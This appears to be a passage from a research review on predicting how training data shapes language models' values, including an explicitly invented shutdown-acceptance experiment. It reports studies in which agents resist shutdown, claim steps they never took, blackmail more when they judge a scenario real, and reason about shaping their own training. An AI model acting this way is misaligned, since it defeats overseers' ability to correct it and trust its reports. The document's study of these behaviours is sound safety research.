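Influence functions worked better on unfamiliar material, but took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the persona vector and 57 seconds for the faster version.

The version that takes less compute did best on a real collection of conversations in which people wrote both the questions and the assistant's replies. Training on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that ranked safest on the vector gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8.

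Researchers disagree about whether the same set of directions can be used for all kinds of data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains share a few directions that were present before fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

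Li, Dai and colleagues found much less in common. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. Their directions came from models that were already misaligned, while the other study's came from the model before training, so the two results may be compatible. Even so, a low score on one vector is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the vectors as a summary "rather than a complete account of the underlying mechanism".

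### Forecasts for an ordinary dataset

Most of these tests used data designed to be harmful. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead made predictions about Dolci, a public dataset that developers use for real post-training. It contains pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers compared the answers using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. If a feature appeared more in the preferred answers, they predicted that training would make it more common.

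They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the data. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. Predictions about particular kinds of question accounted for 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The analysis also found that in some of Dolci's pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. Bhalla and colleagues predicted that training on the dataset would weaken a model's safeguards, and the trained model did score worse on a safety test. It also agreed more readily with users' dubious ideas about physics.

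This is the best evidence that developers can foresee the effects of ordinary data. But the 90% figure comes from questions in Dolci, so it shows how well the method predicts changes on the subjects the data covers. A side effect like the one from insecure code appears on other subjects, and the preferred and rejected answers may contain no sign of it.

### Forecasters trained on past results

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled a record of fine-tuning results so that programs could learn to forecast by checking their predictions against real outcomes. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. They counted a failure as having emerged if its rate rose reliably and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually raises it in that model.

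The final test used the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which the forecasters had trained on. Failures emerged in 95 of the 426 cases. Chen and colleagues scored each forecaster by the chance that it gave a higher probability of failure to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random one where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

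Seventeen leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read a sample of the data and gave a probability. Models that predicted the effects of their own training scored 0.45. Fine-tuning an open model on past results raised its score from 0.55 to 0.68.

The best forecaster, at 0.80, divided the work. One language model explored the dataset and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns, and another used the report to rate how coherently the data would push a model towards each failure. A simple formula then combined four numbers, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

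log odds = −1.97 + 0.96 × (how often this failure emerged in past runs) + 2.40 × (strongest push towards any failure) − 0.50 × (push towards this failure) − 0.19 × (the model's failure rate before training)

If all four are average, the log odds are −1.97, a probability of 12%. If both push scores are one standard deviation above average, the log odds rise to −0.07, or 48%. The two push scores nearly always rise together, so the formula can divide their combined effect between them almost arbitrarily, which explains the odd minus sign before the third number. Leaving out either score made no real difference.

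The past frequency of each failure scored 0.71 by itself, higher than any of the 17 language models. But it can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because it is the same for both. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets on one failure at a time, past frequency scored exactly 0.5 and the full formula scored 0.79. Reading the data was therefore useful once a program combined it with past frequency.

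This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Ye and colleagues' study but was right only 49% of the time on a version of this test where half the failures emerged. In the earlier study, it could name one common behaviour and usually be right. In this test, it had to judge each behaviour separately, including many that did not emerge. When Chen and colleagues gave it the same four numbers the formula used, its score rose to 0.79, but its probabilities were less accurate than the formula's.

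The formula predicts little about how models differ, because only the last of its four numbers depends on the model, and that number has the smallest weight. It has also been tested only on multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious conversations from a real dataset, which usually improved the multiple-choice results a little. In long open-ended conversations, the resulting model was not clearly better than one trained on the full dataset.

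### Small trial runs

A developer can also train a small model on the data and see how it behaves. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving three language models the results of weaker models trained on the same dataset. The three models' prediction scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first result provided.

AI companies already use small training runs to choose pretraining data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that changing the training data generally affects small and large models similarly, even when the large model uses 175 times as much computing power, but that very small models are sometimes poor predictors of the effect on large ones.

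A small trial run's settings also affect how well it predicts the results of a larger one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 pretraining datasets by how well a model with 125 million parameters predicted new text after training on each. They compared this ranking with one from a model eight times as large, whose settings were tuned to each dataset. The two rankings differed greatly when the small model used the usual *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. With a tiny learning rate, their rank correlation was above 0.95.

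A formula for a single training step suggests why:

change in error ≈ −(learning rate × benefit) + ½ × learning rate² × curvature

The benefit is how much learning from the dataset also helps with new text, and the curvature reflects how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has a benefit of 3 and a curvature of 40, and dataset B has a benefit of 2 and a curvature of 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it reduces the error by 0.028, compared with about 0.020 for B. At 0.1, A reduces the error by only 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B looks better. When the learning rate is very small, the curvature term is negligible and the benefit determines the ranking.

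Wang, Wu and colleagues measured errors in predicting text, so their remedy may not work for values. A side effect that takes many large adjustments to develop might not appear at a tiny learning rate.

For side effects, a positive result from a small run seems fairly trustworthy. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their small model, 82% also affected a related model eight times as large. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the search kept only datasets that affected the small model and so can't show how many would affect only a large one. A small run could also miss traits like the liking for owls, which usually passed only between copies of the same starting model.

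### What each method needs

The cheapest methods need access to a model's activations, so outsiders studying a closed model can't use them. The trained forecaster doesn't need that access, but it learns from past training runs that someone has to pay for.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or language model reads the data | The data | A few minutes per dataset | Data that looks harmless; judging many possible failures separately |
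| Averaged activations | Activations and test questions for each suspected behaviour | Roughly a tenth to a quarter of the time for fine-tuning | Very large shifts, and falls |
| Persona vectors | Activations and a vector for each trait | One to two and a half minutes per 1,000 examples in Kowal and colleagues' test | Data unlike the trait, such as wrong arithmetic |
| Features of preferred and rejected answers | Activations, a sparse autoencoder and paired answers | Training the autoencoder | Rare kinds of question |
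| Trained forecaster | A record of past fine-tuning | 154 fine-tuning runs to fit Chen and colleagues' formula, then little per forecast | Differences between models |
| Small trial run | A smaller model | One small training run per dataset | Effects that depend on the size or origin of the model |

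## How rearing experiments could forecast a model's values

Most of these methods predict how a new dataset will change an existing model. Rearing experiments could go further and help predict how a model will behave before anyone trains it. A developer would train models on several chosen corpora, measure their behavior, and then predict the effect of a mixture that none of them had been trained on.

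### An invented experiment on shutdown

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model needs to read about AIs accepting shutdown in order to accept it. Everything in this example is invented, including the results. The developer prepares four corpora of the same length:

| Corpus | Contents |
|---|---|
| Full | Ordinary web text, with whatever it contains about AIs and shutdown |
| Removed | The same text, but with other web pages in place of any document in which an AI accepts shutdown |
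| Contrary | The full corpus, with some random documents replaced by new ones in which an AI resists shutdown |
| Neutral | The full corpus, with as many documents replaced by new ones in which an AI does something unrelated, such as planning bus routes |

The experiment needs a neutral corpus because a language model would have to write the contrary documents, and a large batch of machine-written stories about AI might change a model whatever happens in them. For example, training on either OpenAI's documents about good AI or its documents about bad AI left a model at least as well aligned in conversation as before.

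The contrary documents should also give the AI's reasons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on answers that argue against shutdown because of losses such as unfinished work. Models showed the strongest self-preservation in later conversations when the answers presented these losses as the model's own concern, rather than recommending that the model be kept running without that personal stake.

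The developer trains models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters on each corpus, and repeats each training run with three *seeds*. A seed is a number that determines the model's random starting values and the order of its data. Four corpora, three sizes and three seeds make 36 runs, which would be expensive. Tice and colleagues' models, which were somewhat smaller than the largest ones here, took 20,000 GPU hours each. At that rate, the 12 largest runs alone would take 240,000 GPU hours.

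Every model then gets the same short post-training, which teaches it to use tools but never mentions shutdown. In the test, the model works on 200 simulated tasks, and partway through each one a person asks it to stop and run a shutdown command. Software checks the log to see whether it did. In another 200 tasks, the person asks it to run an equally simple command, such as saving a file. A model that fails at both is probably incompetent rather than resistant to shutdown.

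### What each result would mean

The developer should write down how to interpret the results before seeing them:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All four corpora give the same rate of acceptance | This text does not matter, or the post-training or an easy test hides its effect |
| Removal brings acceptance close to zero | The model needs this text |
| Removal does little, but contrary text lowers acceptance a lot | The model does not need the text, but contrary text can overturn its acceptance |
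| Contrary and neutral text change acceptance equally | Any machine-written text about AI has this effect |
| Contrary text raises acceptance above the neutral rate | Reading about resistance makes it easier for post-training to prevent it |
| Seeds differ more than corpora do | Three seeds are too few |

A moderate fall after removal would be ambiguous because the filtered corpus would still contain stories of resistance, like HAL 9000's. The fall could come from the lack of examples of acceptance or from the higher proportion of resistance. A fifth corpus with neither kind of story would help separate these explanations and bring the total to 45 runs. Even that corpus would contain indirect evidence, such as stories about employees who hand over their work when a manager asks.

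The seeds show how much of a difference could be due to chance. If removal had no effect, any three of the six models at one size would be equally likely to score lowest. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so the three filtered models would have a 1 in 20 chance of all scoring below the three ordinary ones. The chance of this happening at all three sizes would be 1 in 8,000. With one seed and one size, the filtered model would have a 1 in 2 chance of scoring lower.

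The result of a rearing experiment can depend on the random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that an extra early stage of training changed a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a grammar test by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. With only three seeds, one outlier can badly distort the average, so the developer should report every run separately, as the Woods did with their chicks.

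Suppose the average rates of acceptance are as follows:

| Corpus | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Removed | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Contrary | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Neutral | 70% | 76% | 81% |

The largest models would accept shutdown about three times out of four even if their training data included no examples of an AI doing so. Adding such examples would raise that rate a little, while examples of AIs resisting shutdown would lower it by much more.

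### Registering and scoring a forecast

The developer now considers a mixture that none of the models was trained on, in which half of the added documents are contrary and half are neutral. The developer forecasts whether a 9-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture will accept shutdown in at least 60% of tasks.

If the effect is proportional to the dose, the rate should be halfway between 81% and 55%, or 68%. Suppose rates typically vary by 4 points between seeds, and the developer thinks the proportionality assumption could easily put the prediction off by 9 points. Combining the two gives √(4² + 9²), or about 9.8 points. The threshold is 8 points below the prediction, which is 0.81 of this combined uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, the rate has a 79% chance of landing above the threshold, so the developer publishes a probability of 0.8 before training begins.

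Forecasts should leave a wide margin of error for wrong assumptions. Baines and colleagues reversed most of a model's choices by changing 2% of its fine-tuning examples, so half as many examples of a given kind can have much more than half the effect.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

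The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose the developer trains three models on the mixture and they accept shutdown in 71%, 63% and 57% of tasks. Two reach the threshold, so the forecast's average score is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 3 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 scored by always saying 0.5. But a forecaster who knew only that ordinary models accept shutdown 82% of the time might have said 0.95 and scored about 0.30, which is worse than the forecast based on the rearing experiment.

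The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a forecast of 1 has a worse expected score of 0.2. By contrast, the measure on which Chen and colleagues' best forecaster scored 0.80 depends only on how cases are ranked, so exaggerated probabilities can still score well.

One mixture is too few to judge a forecaster. If the effect is not proportional to the dose, the forecasts for all three models will be wrong in the same direction, so they are not three independent tests. The developer would need forecasts for dozens of different mixtures, and could test most of them on the smallest model.

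### What evolution gives a chick

Evolution has shaped a chick's brain before it hatches, whereas a language model starts training with mostly random weights. If an animal's values were innate, rearing experiments on animals would be a poor guide to how a model gets its values from data.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution mostly could not have hardwired values about learned concepts. A person learns the concept of death from experience, and nobody could predict which brain cells will come to represent it, so the genome can't specify a circuit that connects those cells to fear. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees has the same problem, because nobody can know before training where in the network the concept of a tree will be.

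Because the cells of the retina are in predictable places, the genome could specify a circuit that detects something like a cute face and triggers a reward. Turner infers that human values come mostly from fairly simple inborn circuits and a great deal of learning.

One objection is that a concept might end up in about the same place in every brain, where an inborn circuit could find it. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in those born blind, yet they care about others.

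Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. He later gave an 8% chance that the genome can detect several interesting kinds of thought, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lehrman cited evidence that a chick's pecking develops from movements it makes inside the egg, so calling pecking innate doesn't explain how it develops.

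Imprinting came up in the discussion of Turner's essay as a possible counterexample. One commenter proposed that a simple inborn circuit detects large moving things that stay nearby, and that its signal trains a more complex circuit to recognise the parent. The genome would then find a learned concept through a rough substitute, which the commenter called *proxy matching*. This would explain why a chick can become attached to a person or even a glider. Turner replied that imprinting doesn't show that the genome can find an abstract concept such as being cheated, because imprinting relies on things the chick can directly sense.

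Turner's reply fits the chicks' known predispositions, which are for sensory patterns. But the commenter may be right about how some other values develop, since a rough signal can guide learning without representing the final concept.

Another commenter objected that systems for controlling hunger and fear evolved long before the cortex. The commenter argued that the brain learns to predict the body's internal signals, so its concept of a dangerous person becomes connected to fear without the genome having to locate that concept. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that the genome can access abstract concepts this way.

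### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes suspects that a fixed routine makes chicks search for hidden objects in the right place. His theory of the brain explains how simple inborn circuits could still have large effects. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which learns from scratch and makes up more than 90% of the human brain, and a *steering subsystem*, which has fixed routines and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

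Byrnes agrees that the steering subsystem can't directly read learned concepts such as debt or popularity, so it needs its own sensory processing. For example, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that makes it run when a dark shape expands overhead, even if its cortex hasn't learned about birds. But the steering subsystem also determines much of what the learning subsystem learns. A squirrel and a person could have similar learning algorithms and still want different things, because one brain rewards burying nuts and the other rewards social status.

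Byrnes applied this reasoning to AI in an exchange with Scott Viteri. Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that training matters more than architecture for a capable AI, so a model with something like a human childhood could acquire human values. Byrnes asked what would happen if a loving family raised a chess program that searched the house for a board and then played against itself for ten years. The program would have the same surroundings as a child raised there but would learn only about chess.

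Byrnes also argued that a program trained only to predict what it sees and hears would learn to ignore an internal hunger signal, because the signal would not help it predict. Viteri replied that programmers would need to shape how the AI interacts with its surroundings, but could do so lightly. Viteri thus conceded part of Byrnes's point, since the same environment can teach different things to learners with different goals.

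The training objective, including the rewards in post-training, is probably the closest thing a language model has to a steering subsystem. The invented experiment keeps the objective and rewards constant, so evolved structure is not a problem when forecasting one model from others like it. But the results might not hold with different rewards. A better design can test this by giving copies of the 36 pretrained models a second kind of post-training, without repeating the pretraining.

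### Whether early text has a lasting effect

The forecast also assumes that the added documents are spread evenly through training. If models have sensitive periods, the same documents could have a different effect early in training than late in training.

Some networks seem to have sensitive periods. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs, starting with blurred versions and then switching to sharp ones. When the blur lasted for more than about 40 to 60 passes through the data, the networks never fully recovered, even after 160 passes through sharp photographs. Their error rate was up to three times that of networks trained only on sharp photographs. Starting with upside-down photographs did no lasting harm.

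Replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Noise contains no information about the world, but blurred pictures train a network to ignore fine detail. Animals may show a similar pattern, since Achille and colleagues cite evidence that keeping an animal in the dark can prolong its sensitive period. If values work the same way, training a model early on text that contradicts a value could do more lasting harm than removing text about that value from early training.

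*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds sensitive periods even in networks where each layer only adds up weighted inputs. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers and also depended on the data. Sensitive periods therefore don't require anything specific to biology.

But much of the damage can be reversed. Pawlak (2025) repeated the blurring experiment in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* and found that returning the learning rate to its starting value when the sharp pictures appeared removed most of the harm. His learning rate fell by 3% with each pass, so after 60 passes it was about 16% of its original value. Without the reset, the networks had to recover through much smaller adjustments. The falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a sensitive period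 in networks trained at a constant rate.

Language models seem to lack the sensitive period that people have for learning language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on one language and then another. The models learned the second language at least as well as models that had seen both from the start. They also forgot the first language, unlike most adults who emigrate. The models learned the second language less well and retained the first, as people do, only when the researchers penalized changes to the connections that mattered most for the first language.

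The evidence on values is mixed. Tice and colleagues found no early sensitive period for stories about well-behaved AI. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what Aydin and colleagues had proposed. They inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model saw the reflections throughout pretraining, and another saw the same reflections only near the end.

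The model that saw the reflections throughout training made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, while the model that saw them late did no better on these than an ordinary model. The first model also kept its advantage after further training on chemistry. But the model that saw the reflections late was at least as good at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

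Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that the best time to start adding safety material depends on the test. They started at the beginning of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. A later start produced the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that steers away from text the model itself flags as harmful. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the study can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

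*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether models learn most of their goals during particular periods of training. The developer in the invented example can at least test whether timing affects how a model responds to shutdown. The developer could train two more sets of models with the same number of contrary documents, placing them only in the first tenth of training for one set and only in the last tenth for the other. The learning rate usually falls during training, so early text might have a larger effect simply because training adjusts the model more at that stage. Some of these runs should therefore keep the learning rate constant.

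### From small models to large ones

AI companies cannot afford 36 full-sized training runs, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models. There is some reason for optimism, because *Small-to-Large Generalization* found that changes to the data mix mostly affect small and large models alike, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. But its experiments measured how well models predict text, which may be easier to forecast than values.

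Minder and colleagues' results suggest that small rearing experiments can be misleading. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, spreading the reflections throughout pretraining improved results on the moral dilemmas by only about 4 percentage points compared with showing them late. In a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the improvement was 19 points. A developer who had run only the smaller experiment would probably have concluded that timing hardly mattered. The larger model had both more parameters and more data, so it is unclear which made the difference, and the results may also depend on the random seed.

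Some behaviours also carry over from one model to another more reliably than others. Ye and colleagues designed datasets to make a small model act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and 85% of these had the same effect on all five other models they tried. For datasets that made a model encourage drunk driving, the figure was 55%.

Chance may matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first become more alike and then diverge. Only the larger models become more alike again late in training. A large model may therefore be more predictable than the variation between small models suggests.

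Training at three sizes lets the developer test the extrapolation before relying on it. In the invented results, the gap between neutral and contrary text is 10 points at 1 billion parameters and 18 at 3 billion. If each tripling in size adds 8 points, the gap at 9 billion should be 26. The developer could register this prediction before training the 9-billion-parameter models. If the prediction held, a forecast of 34 points at 27 billion would be more credible. A forecast for a model a hundred times larger would not, because that model might have abilities that none of the tested models had. Testing more sizes would reduce this uncertainty, but no affordable experiment can remove it.

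### Judging a model by what it does

The Woods measured which object a chick preferred by recording where the chick stood. A language model can answer questions about itself, so researchers may be tempted to ask whether it would accept shutdown instead of testing it in simulated tasks.

A model's answers about how it would behave are poor evidence of what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the answers with what the models did. The two were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04.

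Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about capable AI agents in general, their answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. The models apparently had some idea of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves. They also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

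What a model says during a task can also be misleading. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 simulated situations where a person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent or delay the outcome in 26% of cases, ranging from 4% to 64% across models. In 43% of these cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log showed that it had never taken the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Experiments therefore need to check logs, as the invented experiment already does.

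The details of the request also matter. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent blocked the outcome in 24% of cases when it was threatened with deletion, but in 12% when it was threatened with restrictions. A forecast about "accepting shutdown" should therefore specify what will happen to the model and who is asking. It should also distinguish resistance from a change in how readily the model answers. Ye and colleagues found that many unrelated datasets raised their measure of shutdown resistance. They think this happened because the trained models answered questions that the original model had often refused or answered with disclaimers.

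A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is harder to deal with. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The difference is large enough to take seriously, though it may have other causes because the researchers did not control which statement the model made.

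A model may also reason about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. There is no evidence that chicks choose which object to stand by in order to influence how later chicks are raised.

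The developer can reduce this problem by using fixed examples in post-training. The model's answers then don't affect what it learns from, so it can't influence the result by choosing them strategically. This would not help with a commercial model whose training relies heavily on rewards for its own outputs.

Test recognition is harder to remove. The developer could make the tasks more realistic, vary the clues that suggest a test, and check whether acceptance changes. Removing papers about AI testing from all four corpora might also help, but it would make the models less like the one whose behaviour the developer wants to forecast. Unchanged acceptance would be reassuring, but a capable model might notice clues that the developer had missed. The developer should therefore also record what happens when people stop the model during ordinary work, and score the forecast against those logs.
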